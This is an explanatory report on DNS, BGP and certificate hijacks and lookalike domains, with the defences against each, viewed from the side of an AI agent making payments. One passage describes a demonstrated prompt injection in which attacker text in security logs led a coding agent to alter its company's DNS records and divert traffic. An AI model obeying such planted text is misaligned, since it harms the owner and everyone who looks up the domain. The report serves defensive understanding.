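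In 2024 the security firm Volexity reported that a Chinese-speaking espionage group it calls StormBamboo had attacked several organisations this way in 2023. The group had compromised an internet provider and was altering the DNS answers the provider's customers received, but only for certain names that programs used to fetch updates. Another security firm, ESET, had already seen the group deliver malware to an international organisation in China through software updates. ESET couldn't tell whether the attackers had broken into the software makers or were intercepting the traffic, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese hackers compromised an ISP to deliver malicious software updates*.

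The domain owners' records were therefore correct, and the software companies would have found nothing wrong by checking them. The customers had no reason for suspicion either. One of the programs was a media player that checked for a newer version of one of its components each time it started. The false server offered a newer version that contained malware. To any user who noticed, this looked like an ordinary update.

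According to Volexity, this worked because the group seemed to choose programs with insecure update mechanisms. These programs fetched updates over plain HTTP, which has no certificate check, and "did not properly validate digital signatures of installers". A software maker can sign an installer with a private key and build the matching public key into its update program. The program then refuses any file the maker didn't sign, wherever the file came from. If that check had been working, the update would have failed after a false DNS answer, and the computer would not have been infected.

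The group's choice of programs is some evidence that signatures matter. An attacker who can alter DNS answers at an internet provider could presumably divert almost any program's updates, but this one went after programs with weak checks. The evidence is limited because Volexity could see only the attacks it investigated, and the group may have had other reasons for its choices, such as which programs its targets used.

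The false answers stopped after the provider updated some of its equipment and left some offline. Volexity never confirmed how the attackers had altered the answers. In an earlier case, Volexity had found malware made for this purpose on the target's firewall, so the tampering can happen inside an organisation's network as well as at its provider.

PlushDaemon, a China-aligned espionage group, tampered with routers and other network devices. ESET's *Chinese PlushDaemon group compromises network devices for adversary-in-the-middle attacks* (2025) describes an implant that sent every DNS query passing through the device to a malicious server. That server replied with the address of another machine, which supplied false updates. The group hijacked updates for several popular Chinese programs this way and used them to install its spying tools on Windows computers. Cleaning or replacing the router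 should end such a hijack, but the owner would first need a reason to suspect one.

The affected programs presumably didn't check that files were signed by the software's maker, or did so badly, because a proper check should have rejected PlushDaemon's downloaders. Checking the server's certificate would also have made the attack harder, because taking over a router near the victim doesn't by itself give an attacker a certificate for the software maker's domain.

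Notepad++, a free text editor for Windows, shows why a program might need both protections. In February 2026 the project reported that attackers had compromised its hosting company. Starting in June 2025, they had diverted update requests from selected users to their own servers, which pointed the update program to malicious installers. The hosting company believed that the attackers lost access to the server in September, but they kept some internal passwords that could have let them keep diverting requests until 2 December 2025. Most users received normal updates throughout, which helps explain why the attack took so long to discover.

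The attackers seem not to have changed Notepad++'s domain records. The update program looked up the right name, got the right address and reached the genuine website, where the attackers could interfere with the reply. Correct DNS answers and a valid certificate would not have prevented that. The project said the attackers had targeted weak verification in older versions of the editor. From version 8.8.9, released in December 2025, the update program checks the installer's certificate and signature. The project also began signing the message that tells the program which installer to fetch, and planned to make checking that signature compulsory from version 8.9.2.

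In all three cases, a signature on the download would have protected users where they were exposed, even though the attackers worked in three different places. This protection would fail if the attackers stole the signing key or if the program continued after the signature check failed.

Signatures can help an agent when it installs software, but only part of its work is like installing an update. An update program deals with one maker and can come with that maker's key built in, while the printing firm's agent has to deal with any supplier that sends an invoice.

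### What a signed DNS answer proves

A resolver that uses DNSSEC checks the signatures behind an answer for pay.example.com roughly like this:

1. The owner of example.com signs its records with a private key and publishes the matching public key in DNS.
2. The registry for .com publishes a fingerprint of that public key, in what is known as a DS record, and signs the fingerprint with its own key.
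3. The root publishes a fingerprint of the key for .com in the same way. Resolvers that check signatures have the root's public key in advance.
4. Such a resolver follows the signatures from the root to com to example.com. If one of them doesn't match, it returns an error instead of an address.

A successful check proves that whoever holds the key for example.com published this answer and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't prove that the address is correct, that the owner is honest or that packets sent to the address will arrive there. An attacker can divert the traffic with a false BGP announcement without changing the signed answer.

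In April 2026, an attacker hijacked the domain of eth.limo, a service that lets ordinary browsers open websites with names in the Ethereum naming system. According to the service's timeline (eth.limo, 2026), the attacker impersonated a member of the eth.limo team on the evening of 17 April and got control of its account at the registrar EasyDNS. The attacker changed the domain's name servers at 02:23 Eastern time the next morning, and automatic alerts that the site was down woke the operators. EasyDNS gave them back their account and reversed the changes at 07:49, almost five and a half hours later.

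The attacker had changed the name servers but didn't have the key for signing the records. Resolvers that checked signatures found that the false answers didn't match the genuine fingerprint and returned errors, so their users couldn't reach eth.limo. Other resolvers may have passed on the false answers, but the service believes the attacker never obtained a valid certificate, so browsers would have refused to connect or shown a warning. eth.limo reported no known harm to users.

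DNSSEC may also have helped prevent fraudulent certificates, because a rule requiring certificate authorities to check its signatures had taken effect a month before the attack. Any authority that followed the rule would have got an error when it looked up eth.limo's records and could not have issued a certificate. If this account is right, signing a domain now gives some protection even to visitors whose resolvers ignore the signatures.

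But the attacker could have avoided this problem by changing the key fingerprint in the domain's DS record. Stéphane Bortzmeyer, an engineer at the French registry Afnic, found it funny that the hijacker "could have changed the DS but he forgot". He points out in *Hijacking of eth.limo* (2026) that an owner normally sets the fingerprint through the same registrar account as the name servers. Anyone who controls that account can replace the fingerprint with one for their own key, or remove it so that the domain counts as unsigned. Resolvers will accept the false answers once the old fingerprint has expired from their caches.

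Parameter reports that in November 2025, attackers compromised the registrar NameSilo and removed DNSSEC from the domains of two cryptocurrency exchanges, Aerodrome and Velodrome. It puts the losses at more than $700,000. The report is brief and second-hand, so the figure is somewhat uncertain, but the method is consistent with how DNSSEC works. DNSSEC signatures protect the owner's records on their way to the resolver, but a registrar that accepts an impostor as the owner will publish the fingerprint of the impostor's key.

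DNSSEC looks more promising against attacks like StormBamboo's, where the records are correct but someone alters the answers on the way. IMDA, Singapore's telecoms regulator, recommends it for this purpose in *StormBamboo uses Internet Service Providers to deploy DNS poisoning campaign*. It works only if the software maker has signed its domain and the signatures are checked after the point of tampering. Most computers leave that check to a resolver elsewhere, and will usually accept an answer that an attacker alters on its way back from the resolver. The same is true of an agent's harness, unless it checks the signatures itself or has an encrypted connection to a resolver that does.

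Adoption is also uneven. The root and most top-level domains are signed, but only a small minority of .com domains are, so an agent that refused to visit unsigned domains would be unable to do most of its work. Most internet users still depend on resolvers that don't check signatures. For those whose resolvers do check, a mistake with the keys can make a signed domain unreachable.

### Locking the record, and who may unlock it

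Talos recommended a different protection, the registry lock. It prevents changes to a domain's main records until somebody confirms them through a separate channel, such as a phone call to a person named in advance, so a stolen password alone is not enough. Adamitis and colleagues thought that the Sea Turtle attackers could not have redirected their targets if more country registries had offered such locks. That is probably a little too strong, since the attackers had also compromised one registry, and a lock is no more trustworthy than the organisation that operates it.

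A lock also covers only what the registry holds, mainly the list of name servers and the DNSSEC fingerprint. The address for pay.example.com is usually stored in an account with a DNS provider, and somebody who gets into that account can change the address without touching the registry. Owners therefore need to protect the DNS account as well.

For owners who couldn't get a lock, Talos recommended a second login factor, which CISA also required. This stops an attacker who has only a password, but it may not stop one who persuades the registrar's staff to hand over the account. After the eth.limo hijack, Parameter described a registrar service called Domainsure that has no account recovery. An impostor therefore can't use recovery to take over an account, but an owner who loses the login can't use it to regain access.

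Companies now also give AI agents access to these accounts. On 9 August 2026, at the DEF CON security conference, the firm Tenet Security demonstrated how a coding agent could be made to tamper with its owner's domain records. Le Fil IA's *La faille de sécurité d'un agent IA ayant détourné le DNS* (2026), a French summary of a VentureBeat article, describes the demonstration. The agent had permission to edit a company's DNS records and was doing a routine review of security logs. The logs contained text from an attacker, which the agent treated as an instruction. It changed one record and added another, which made it possible to divert the company's web and email traffic.

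In Tenet's tests, a second agent, Claude Code running the model Sonnet 4.6, followed the planted instruction in nine out of ten attempts. This was a small test of a single model, so it is little evidence of how often other agents would do the same. Tenet also counted 48 organisations exposed to attack by a similar arrangement, but the count doesn't show whether any of them had been attacked.

The demonstration began as prompt injection, but it would misdirect everyone else who looked up the company's correct name, including customers' agents. The company's security tools did not flag the changes, because the coding agent had used valid credentials and had permission to make them.

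Steve Wilson, an executive at the security company Exabeam, proposed a remedy that resembles a registry lock. The agent could propose a change to a DNS record but could not approve it. Software outside the model would use fixed rules to allow changes the company had defined as safe and send ambiguous or high-impact ones to a named person. That person would need to see the exact record and its new value, because an agent misled by an attacker's text might repeat the attacker's reasons for the change.

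## What has happened when network routes were hijacked, and did encryption help?

Locking and signing a domain's records doesn't control the route that packets take afterwards. If a false BGP announcement diverts traffic for the paper supplier's IP address, a thief's server can answer at that address. Almost every payment page now uses an encrypted connection, but this protects the printing firm only if the thief has no certificate for pay.example.com. In that case the harness should refuse to connect, and the firm loses some time rather than $400.

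This is roughly what happened in a 2018 theft from users of the website MyEtherWallet, except that some people overrode the refusal. In two thefts in 2022, the attackers had valid certificates, so encryption did not protect the victims. All three cases involve cryptocurrency, probably because a thief can move it quickly and nobody can reverse the payment.

### MyEtherWallet, April 2018

MyEtherWallet lets people manage the cryptocurrency Ether. In 2018 it relied on Route 53, Amazon's DNS service, to answer queries about its domain. On 24 April a network called eNET announced that it could reach several blocks of addresses belonging to Route 53. *What Happened?* (Siddiqui, 2018), an analysis for the Internet Society, uses public records of BGP announcements to show that the false routes lasted from 11:05 to about 12:55 UTC.

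Resolvers looking up MyEtherWallet sent their queries to the correct addresses, but the queries reached an impostor server, which gave a false address for the site. Nobody had changed the site's domain records. Visitors ended up at a server in Russia, according to Virus Bulletin's *$150k in cryptocurrency stolen through combined BGP-DNS hijack* (2018). The network-monitoring company ThousandEyes cites reports that the thieves stole more than $150,000.

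The false server had no valid certificate, so browsers showed a warning. Madory notes in *What can be learned from recent BGP hijacks targeting cryptocurrency services?* that the victims clicked past it. Encryption therefore protected anyone who heeded the warning. The loss figure excludes visitors who saw the warning and left, and there may have been many.

The false routes also didn't reach everyone. Each BGP announcement covers a block of addresses. Cloudflare explains that routers prefer a false route if it covers a smaller block than the genuine one, or if it covers the same block and has another advantage, such as a shorter path. eNET's blocks were smaller, so any router that accepted them would have preferred them. But several large networks, including Level 3, Cogent and NTT, filtered them out. Hurricane Electric, which exchanges routes with thousands of networks, passed them on.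 According to Siddiqui, the monitoring company Dyn saw the false routes at only 15% of its measuring points. Two people who opened MyEtherWallet in the same minute could have reached different servers, depending on their internet providers.

### KLAYswap, February 2022

On 3 February 2022, attackers stole about $2 million from users of KLAYswap, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange, without interfering with its servers or its domain. KLAYswap's pages loaded code from Kakao, a Korean technology company. The attackers hijacked the addresses of the Kakao server that supplied the code and sent visitors an altered version that redirected their transactions. Birge-Lee, Wang and colleagues report in *Attackers exploit fundamental flaw in the web's security to steal $2 million* that the attackers kept only about $1 million, because they lost much of the rest to fees and exchange rates.

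Internet Society's *KlaySwap* puts the theft at $1.9 million. KLAYswap said the attack lasted two hours, but routing data show false routes on and off from 01:04 to 04:00 UTC. The false routes seem to have entered the internet through Zayo, a large American network, and named a Korean hosting company, Dreamline, as their origin. Dreamline was the registered holder of the addresses, but it had no direct connection to Zayo and had never announced those blocks.

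During the hijack, the attackers obtained a valid certificate for Kakao's server from ZeroSSL, a certificate authority, so browsers loaded the altered code over an encrypted connection and showed no warning. Birge-Lee and colleagues knew of no earlier real attack that had bypassed the web's encryption so completely.

Phill Hallam-Baker, who worked on the early web and its certificate system, objected in a comment on their post. He blamed KLAYswap, arguing that a company that moves $2 million shouldn't let its security depend on code running in a visitor's browser. He wrote that web certificates were meant to make shopping online as secure as shopping in person, and "nothing more". Birge-Lee agreed that better web development would have prevented this particular attack, but replied that the attackers could have hijacked KLAYswap's own domain instead. Both seem right. Using fewer outside services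 leaves fewer addresses worth hijacking, which matters for an agent that calls a dozen of them in one task, but the site's own address can still be hijacked.

### Celer Bridge, August 2022

Celer Bridge moves cryptocurrency between blockchains. Its web interface relied on a server hosted by Amazon for a list of contract addresses, the destinations on each blockchain where users send their assets. On 17 August 2022 attackers diverted a block of 256 Amazon internet addresses that included this server's. Their own server then returned a list containing addresses of contracts they had written. Kacherginsky, in *Celer Bridge incident analysis*, a report for the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, counts 32 victims who lost $235,000 in total, including one who lost $156,000.

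The false route appeared at 19:39 UTC. By 19:42, GoGetSSL, a Latvian provider, had issued a new, valid certificate for the server's name, and at 19:51 the first victim lost money. The last theft came at 21:49, seven minutes before Celer shared reports of the attack on Twitter. Kacherginsky says the attack lasted about three hours. Madory saw the false route come and go several times before it disappeared for good at 22:07. Amazon began announcing the same small block an hour later.

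### What would an agent have received?

In the MyEtherWallet hijack, an agent would most likely have received an error. Unless somebody had turned off the certificate check, the networking software in the agent's harness would have rejected the certificate before sending anything. Stopping there is safer than clicking through the warning, as some people did, but experiments are needed to find out what agents do after such an error.

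In the KLAYswap attack, the result for an AI agent would have depended on its tools. A tool that only fetches text would have returned the genuine page, because KLAYswap's own server was unaffected, but it couldn't have made a trade. A browser tool would have run the altered version of Kakao's code. The model would have read KLAYswap's genuine text, pressed its genuine buttons and sent the money to the attackers, because it would have had no reason to read the altered code while making a trade. It could have noticed the wrong recipient only if the wallet displayed it and the model knew the right one.

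Celer is the closest of the three to an agent's ordinary work, since a program requested data from a server and acted on the reply. An agent requesting the same list would have received a correctly formatted one, with one long string of digits and letters replaced by another. The model would have had no basis for judging the string. This is very close to the case where a guardrail reads the same text whether or not the request was misdirected. Testing the contract first might not have helped, because the attackers' contract imitated the official one and forwarded other kinds of request to it.

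Kacherginsky advises users to compare a contract address with the project's official documentation. An agent could do that too, provided nobody has hijacked the server that hosts the documentation.

### How a hijack misleads a certificate authority

A certificate authority usually checks over the network that an applicant controls a domain, so a false route can send that check to an attacker, who returns the expected response. This is hard to avoid for a new website, which has no earlier certificate that could be used to prove control.

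Birge-Lee, Sun and colleagues (2018) demonstrated the problem in *Bamboozling Certificate Authorities with BGP*, more than three years before the KLAYswap theft. To avoid harming anyone, they hijacked only addresses they controlled, which hosted domains they had registered for the test. The five largest certificate authorities at the time, Let's Encrypt, GoDaddy, Comodo, Symantec and GlobalSign, all issued certificates to the researchers, who were acting as the attacker.

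Birge-Lee and colleagues then examined the domains in 1.8 million certificates. For 72% of the domains, a network anywhere on the internet could have obtained a certificate by announcing a smaller block of addresses that included the server's. For the average domain, 70% of networks could also have obtained one by falsely announcing exactly the same block. These figures overstate the danger now, because they describe the internet of 2018 and authorities that mostly checked from one place. Even so, the vulnerability was common enough that the KLAYswap and Celer hijacks are hard to dismiss as freak events.

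A certificate obtained through a hijack can also remain valid after the hijack ends. The false route to Celer's server lasted less than three hours, while a certificate issued today can be valid for 200 days. After recovering the route, the owner therefore still has to get the certificate authority to revoke the certificate.

Birge-Lee and colleagues proposed two remedies. A certificate authority could check the domain from several places on the internet, or it could watch BGP and delay a certificate when the route to the domain looks suspiciously new. The delay would force an attacker to keep a hijack going for several hours, giving network operators time to react. It would have suited the Celer case well, where the certificate appeared three minutes after the false route. The CA/Browser Forum chose to require the checks from several places.

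### Checking from several places

Let's Encrypt began checking from several places in February 2020, partly because of the 2018 experiments, and had issued over a billion certificates this way by early 2022. This didn't protect Kakao or Celer, because the attackers got their certificates from other companies. Any recognised authority can issue a certificate for any domain, so careful checks at one authority give little protection if others are less careful.

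A domain owner can publish a CAA record, a DNS record listing the authorities that may issue certificates for the domain. Every authority must check for this record and obey it. Before the attack, Celer used certificates from Let's Encrypt and Amazon. A CAA record listing only those two should have made GoGetSSL refuse the attacker's request, as long as GoGetSSL received the genuine record.

CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC067v3* (2024) made checks from several places compulsory for all authorities. It cited reports on KLAYswap and Celer as part of the reason, and none of the 22 certificate issuers that voted opposed it. The rule then took effect in stages:

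- From March 2025, an authority had to check from at least two remote places, but it could issue the certificate even if they disagreed with its own result.
- From September 2025, too many disagreements meant that it could not issue the certificate.
- From March 2026, it needed at least three remote places, and the requirement for two world regions took effect.

The minimum is now four and will soon be five. The CA/Browser Forum also forbids the different places from sharing stored DNS answers, so that one false answer can't affect several of them.

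These checks work well when an attacker announces the same block of addresses that its owner announces. Only part of the internet follows the false route, so some of the authority's remote checks should still reach the real server. This kind of attack is the stated target of both the ballot and the rule.

Checks from several places work much less well when the attacker announces a smaller block of addresses, because routers prefer the smaller block wherever they accept it. The attackers did this in both 2022 cases. According to Madory, every BGP monitoring point that received the false announcement in the Celer case received it through the same small hosting company. An authority checking from five places would probably have reached the impostor from all five and issued the certificate. The outcome is less certain for KLAYswap, but the attackers there made the same type of announcement. The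 rule cites both thefts, but on its own it would probably have failed to prevent at least one of them.

When a hijacker announces a smaller block of addresses, a certificate authority depends on networks that reject the false route. The CA/Browser Forum requires the authority's remote checks to run over networks that take measures against routing incidents. It recommends, but does not require, that these networks drop announcements that contradict a signed record of who may make them.

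A certificate authority also needs a genuine answer from the domain's DNS servers, and an attacker can divert traffic meant for those servers, as happened in the MyEtherWallet attack. *How Effective is Multiple-Vantage-Point Domain Control Validation?* (Cimaszewski, Birge-Lee and colleagues, 2023) includes attacks on DNS servers in its framework for measuring how secure domain control checks are. If the domain is signed with DNSSEC, the authority's DNSSEC checks should catch forged answers.

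### Public logs of certificates

The public logs that CISA used to tell agencies about new certificates for their domains are called certificate transparency logs. Chrome, Safari and Firefox reject publicly trusted certificates without proof of logging, so certificate authorities now log nearly all of them. The software libraries that ordinary programs use for web requests generally don't check for this proof, so a harness built on one would accept an unlogged certificate.

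Logging prevents theft only if somebody at the company sees an alert and acts on it. GoGetSSL's certificate for Celer's server was valid, and a browser or a harness could not have detected that Celer hadn't ordered it. The certificate appeared nine minutes before the first theft but more than two hours before the last. If an alert had reached someone able to shut down the web interface within half an hour, many of the victims might have kept their money.

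At KLAYswap the forged certificate was for Kakao's server, so KLAYswap would have had to monitor certificates issued for another company's domain name. Kacherginsky recommends monitoring a project's dependencies as well as the project. For the printing firm's agent this soon becomes impractical, because suppliers regularly replace their certificates, sometimes with one from a different authority, and only the supplier knows which replacements are genuine.

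### Signed route origins

The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) lets the holder of a block of addresses sign a record, called a ROA, that names the network allowed to announce the block. The record can set a limit on how small an announced block may be. Other networks that download these records can compare them with the announcements they receive and drop any announcement that contradicts a record.

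No such records existed for the Kakao addresses. Internet Society staff thought suitable records would have prevented the KLAYswap hijack or at least limited how far the false routes spread.

A record did cover Celer's server. In it, Amazon allowed any of three of its networks to announce parts of the address space, in blocks as small as 256 addresses. The attackers' announcement falsely gave one of those networks as its origin, so it passed the origin check. Madory points out that this check mainly exists to limit accidents, since it can't stop a "determined adversary" from putting a false origin in the announcement.

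A stricter record would still have helped. Cloudflare and Comcast permit only the block sizes that they announce. Amazon was announcing a block of about two million addresses, so a strict record would have made the attackers' block of 256 invalid. Arelion, the large network that carried the false route, rejects invalid announcements. The attackers could have announced the full block instead, but they would have had to compete with Amazon's own announcement. However, the owner of a strict record has to update it whenever it changes a route, and updates take time to spread. Amazon announced the small block itself after the attack, and under a strict record other networks would have rejected that announcement too until Amazon changed the record.

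Use of signed origins has grown a good deal since early 2022, when they covered about 35% of the global routing table. The *IPv4 Routing Table Report* (2026) from APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, found valid records for 614,359 of 1,033,567 entries (59%) on 14 February 2026. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* cites a July 2026 count by Hurricane Electric of 67% of all blocks and 66% of those with the older IPv4 addresses. The two counts may use different methods, so the difference between them may not all be growth. Many of China's routes were unsigned until its networks signed records for most of them within weeks, according to the network-monitoring company Kentik.

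These percentages overstate the protection. Amazon's loose record would have counted as coverage in 2022. A record also helps only where networks check it, and some evidently don't. The routing table APNIC examined in February still contained 1,447 entries that contradicted a signed record. Most are probably mistakes rather than attacks, but a network that dropped invalid routes would not have passed them on.

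### Signed lists of providers

A newer kind of record, Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA), addresses the forged origins that RPKI's older records can't detect. A network's operator signs a list of its providers, the networks it pays to carry its traffic to the rest of the internet. When another network receives a route, it checks the path against these lists. If the path shows a network using a provider that isn't on its list, the route is invalid.

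ASPA would probably have exposed both of the 2022 hijacks. The false route to Celer's server showed Amazon connecting to the whole internet through QuickHostUK, a small hosting company that may have been a victim too. Amazon is very unlikely to have listed it as a provider. The KLAYswap routes showed Dreamline connected directly to Zayo. In each case, the real network would have needed to publish a signed list of its providers, and the networks that passed on the route would have needed to check it. Not every network has to take part. In an example from APNIC (2026), one network accepts a bad route without checking it, but the next network still detects it.

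More elaborate forgeries can still pass the check. APNIC notes that they work only if certain other networks haven't published lists, and that they make the path longer, which makes it less attractive to routers. But a longer path is a disadvantage only against another announcement of the same block, so owners would still need strict origin records to deal with smaller blocks.

Few networks use ASPA so far. APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) counted 556 networks with a signed list at the end of 2025, up from 87 a year earlier, and put the share in early 2026 at about 0.5% of all networks. By July 2026 the share was 2.54%, according to the Hurricane Electric count that Ipregistry cites. Three of the five regional address registries supported the lists by then, and the other two were due to follow by the end of the year. Checking routes against the lists is harder than publishing one.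 In July APNIC described the amount of checking on the public internet as low, though several router makers had released support for it or were working on it. An agent's owner can't yet count on ASPA to stop a hijack.

### A hijack in 2025

In July 2025, attackers combined a false route with social engineering, which means deceiving people. APNIC's *RPKI vs social engineering* (2026) describes the case, which APNIC studied with LACNIC, the registry for Latin America and the Caribbean. LACNIC attributes the failure to weaknesses in "provider onboarding", the process by which a network provider takes on new customers. Even with signed records, a provider still needs to check who its customers are. The case resembles the domain thefts in which somebody talked a registrar's staff into handing over an account.

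The first report of the hijack came from a person whose email didn't arrive. The mail server had accepted the messages, so to the sender everything seemed to have worked. An agent sending an invoice or a confirmation would have received the same acceptance and reported the task as done.

The victims of the MyEtherWallet, KLAYswap and Celer thefts were people using websites, and the 2025 case came to light through an email user rather than an AI agent. This is only weak evidence that hijacks haven't affected agents, because public routing data show which addresses a network announced and when, but not which programs sent requests to those addresses during the hijack. To find out whether an agent had been affected, its owner would have to learn of the hijack and compare its times with the agent's logs.

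## How common are lookalike names, and how much traffic do they catch?

A thief who wants the printing firm's $400 can register a lookalike of the paper supplier's domain and put it on a forged invoice, without hijacking anything. The certificate check won't stop the payment.

Typosquatting uses a misspelling, such as exampel.com for example.com. Combosquatting keeps the brand name intact and adds something to it, as in secure-example.com. Figures on both are easy to misread because people confuse the number of lookalike names registered, the number that do harm, and the number of visits they receive. Millions of lookalike names have been registered. Far fewer do harm, though the number depends heavily on what is considered harmful. Visits matter most for estimating how often an agent would end up at a lookalike, but hardly anyone has measured them.

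### How many lookalikes exist?

Researchers usually count misspellings by generating the plausible typos of a popular name and checking which ones are registered. A single edit adds a character, drops one, replaces one or swaps two neighbours. Domain names normally use 37 characters (26 letters, ten digits and the hyphen), so a name of n characters has up to 75n + 36 variants at one edit. A seven-letter name has about 560 variants at one edit and well over 100,000 at two, so the total depends a lot on how many edits the researchers allow.

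In *Measuring the Perpetrators and Funders of Typosquatting*, Moore and Edelman (2010) found 1.9 million registered names within two edits of 3,264 .com sites that were popular in June 2009. Many were ordinary names that happened to be close, so Moore and Edelman inspected 2,195 by hand and used the results to correct the total. They estimated 938,000 typo domains, about 280 per site, with a 95% confidence interval from 711,000 to 1.24 million.

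*The Long "Taile" of Typosquatting Domain Names* (Szurdi, Kocso and colleagues, 2014) counted only names one edit away from a site's name, but it covered 488,113 .com sites, including many with little traffic. In March 2013, 4.7 million such names were registered, and only 6.8% of them were close to one of the 10,000 most popular sites. In their slides, Szurdi and colleagues put the number at 230,000 for the top 3,264 sites. That is a quarter of the earlier estimate, which seems to be largely because one edit is a stricter test than two.

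They also inspected 4,000 names by hand and found that, for less popular sites, only about half of the candidates were really typos of the site they resembled. Extrapolating from this, they estimated that a fifth of all .com domains were true typos of other domains, including misspellings that companies had registered to protect themselves.

*Seven Months' Worth of Mistakes* (Agten, Joosen and colleagues, 2015) generated 28,179 typos of the 500 most popular sites' names and visited them every day from April to October 2013. It found a web page at 61% of these names at least once. *The Landscape of Domain Name Typosquatting* (2016), a survey, lists a 2007 study in which only 7% of 1.9 million possible typos were in use. The two studies tested different kinds of typos, so these figures don't show a ninefold rise. The 2015 study tried only the likeliest slips, such as hitting a neighbouring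 key, which came to about 56 names per site. The 2007 study tried almost 700 per site, most of which would attract few visitors.

No one can list every possible combosquatting name, because a squatter can add any words they like to a trademark. So Kintis, Miramirkhani and colleagues (*Hiding in Plain Sight*, 2017) searched 468 billion DNS records from 2011 to 2016 for names that contained one of 268 trademarks, and found 2.7 million. On any given day, there were almost a hundred times as many active combosquatting domains as typosquatting domains for the same brands. Their records came mostly from the United States, and they had to leave out brands such as Citi, whose name also appears in ordinary words like "cities" and "citizen".

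The largest recent count comes from *Squatspotting* (Wung, Kranig and colleagues, 2025), which combined these methods and also changed the ending of the name, for instance from .com to .org. In September 2024 it found 2,305,556 lookalikes of 721 popular sites, and every lookalike led to a network address. Almost half had both a one-letter edit and a different ending, so a search limited to .com would have missed many of them. But the count also includes names that belong to unrelated, legitimate businesses, such as amazon-rainforest-tours.org.

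### How many do harm?

Estimates of the harmful share range from most lookalikes to almost none, mainly because researchers have used the word "malicious" for very different things.

| Researchers | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agten and colleagues | Typo domains that profited from the mistake on at least one day, including by showing advertisements | 79% of active typo domains |
| Agten and colleagues | Scam pages | 2.4% of pages visited |
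| Szurdi and colleagues | Typo domains that Google listed for malware | 0.16% of true typo domains |
| Kintis and colleagues | Names on public blocklists or in records of malware, spam or espionage | 0.8% of combosquatting domains |
| Wung and colleagues | Names that Google flagged, and others served by the same machines | 0.25% of lookalikes that led to an address |

The 79% is mostly advertising. Moore and Edelman had already found pay-per-click advertisements on 80% of the typo domains they could classify. On one misspelling of Expedia, the top advertisement was for Expedia itself, with competitors' advertisements just below. Expedia therefore paid Google whenever someone who had mistyped its name clicked that advertisement to reach the right site.

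Relatively few people seemed to be making the money. Of the typo domains with Google advertisements, 63% used one of five advertising accounts. Moore and Edelman concluded that Google and the other advertising platforms could stop much of the practice by refusing to pay. Edelman disclosed that he was a lawyer in a case against Google over these advertisements, which is a reason to read that conclusion with some care but doesn't change the counts.

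The lowest figures in the table are probably too low. Blocklists are slow to list abusive domains, and Kintis and colleagues found that a fifth of the abusive domains reached a public list only about 100 days after first appearing in DNS records. Some squatters also hide from researchers. Of the 285,000 typo domains that Moore and Edelman's software tried to visit, 124,000 blocked it. Agten and colleagues got blank pages from some domains but saw content on them when connecting through another country.

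A lookalike domain can also become harmful after somebody has checked it. Agten and colleagues tracked lookalikes for seven months, during which one domain changed category 79 times. A misspelling of YouTube's address switched between advertisements, paid referrals and scams from one visit to the next. But 65% of the domains they called malicious stayed in one category throughout, presumably advertisements in most cases.

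People can also exaggerate how dangerous typo domains are compared with other websites. Google had listed 1.9% of the popular .com sites for malware at some point, about 12 times the share for their typos. Szurdi and colleagues found the same pattern on all 12 blocklists they checked, including Google's. This may be partly because blocklists cover busy sites more thoroughly, but the result still counts against treating every misspelled name as an attack.

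### New names and fake AI brands

Examining names as they appear can avoid the delay in blocklists. In *DomainLynx*, Chiba, Nakano and Koide (2025) used a language model to examine 2,099,184 names first seen in January 2024. The model flagged 34,359 (1.6%) as squatting. Of the flagged names, 68% were combosquatting. Only 14% imitated one of the 1,000 most popular sites, while 61% imitated sites ranked between 10,000 and 100,000.

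At least one of 89 security tools flagged 27.8% of these names, or 0.46% of all the new names. A single tool can flag a harmless site by mistake, and all 89 may have missed a new malicious one, so neither 0.46% nor 1.6% is a firm figure for the share of new names that were malicious.

The main accuracy test used only known squatting domains, so it doesn't show how often the system flags innocent ones. Even a 1% error rate on innocent names would produce about 20,000 false alarms, more than half the number it flagged. Chiba and colleagues checked all 34,359 flagged names by hand more than a month later and found no clear sign of a legitimate public service at any of them. This is fairly reassuring, although somebody may have bought a name for an innocent purpose and not used it yet.

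Squatters also imitate AI products. The Hacker News' *186 Fake AI Domains Redirect Users to ClickFix Lures* (2026) describes a November report by the security company Island on 186 domains that imitate 27 AI brands, including Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Many contain simple typos such as "cluade" or "preplexity". Island found three outcomes for visitors: a fake verification page that tries to get them to run a command, a "security check" that installs a browser hijacker, and a family of Chrome extensions that redirect searches.

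The extensions had 972,000 declared users, but that figure doesn't measure how many people the 186 domains caught, because it isn't a count of visits and people can also find extensions in Chrome's own store. Jungco (2026), in *186 Fake AI Domains Tied to ClickFix, Search Hijacks*, says that only some of the domains led to harmful pages.

Some of the 186 were "parked", meaning that they had no real website and earned money from whoever arrived. In the older studies, parked domains mostly showed advertisements. In December 2025 the security company Infoblox described how owners of parked domains now sell their visitors to advertisers, who may pass the visitors through several other companies before they reach a scam or malware. The domain's owner may not know where a particular visitor ends up. A study that counts parked domains as harmless could therefore miss some of the danger.

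### How many visits do they receive?

These counts don't measure how many people visit lookalike domains. Szurdi and colleagues explicitly left open whether typos of less popular sites get much traffic, and Agten and colleagues made the daily visits in their study themselves.

Kintis and colleagues came closest to measuring visits, because their records included DNS lookup counts from a large American internet provider. Lookups of combosquatting names grew steadily from 2011, while lookups of the known abusive ones stayed roughly level. Lookups are an imperfect measure of visits, because resolvers store answers, so one lookup may cover many visits, and some lookups come from security scanners and other programs.

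Measuring this traffic directly requires owning the lookalike domains, so Szurdi and Christin (2017), in *Email Typosquatting*, registered 76 misspelled domains, mostly of email and internet providers, and collected the email that arrived between June 2016 and January 2017. An ethics board approved the experiment, and software removed sensitive details before storage. At the observed rate, the domains would receive about 119 million emails a year, nearly all of them spam. After filtering, about 6,000 emails a year, roughly one in 20,000 of the total, had gone astray because somebody mistyped an address. Mistakes in email programs' server settings added between 415 and 5,970 more.

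A few years earlier, the security firm Godai Group had collected 120,000 emails in six months with only 30 domains, according to SecurityWeek. Szurdi and Christin point out that Godai didn't say whether it had removed spam. If it hadn't, the two experiments' results may not conflict.

The traffic was also very uneven. Among 27 domains that imitated email providers, two received most of the misaddressed mail and 12 received 99% of it. The domains that received the most were typos that are easy to make and hard to notice, in the names of very popular services. Multiplying the average traffic per domain by the number of lookalikes in the world would therefore greatly overestimate the total.

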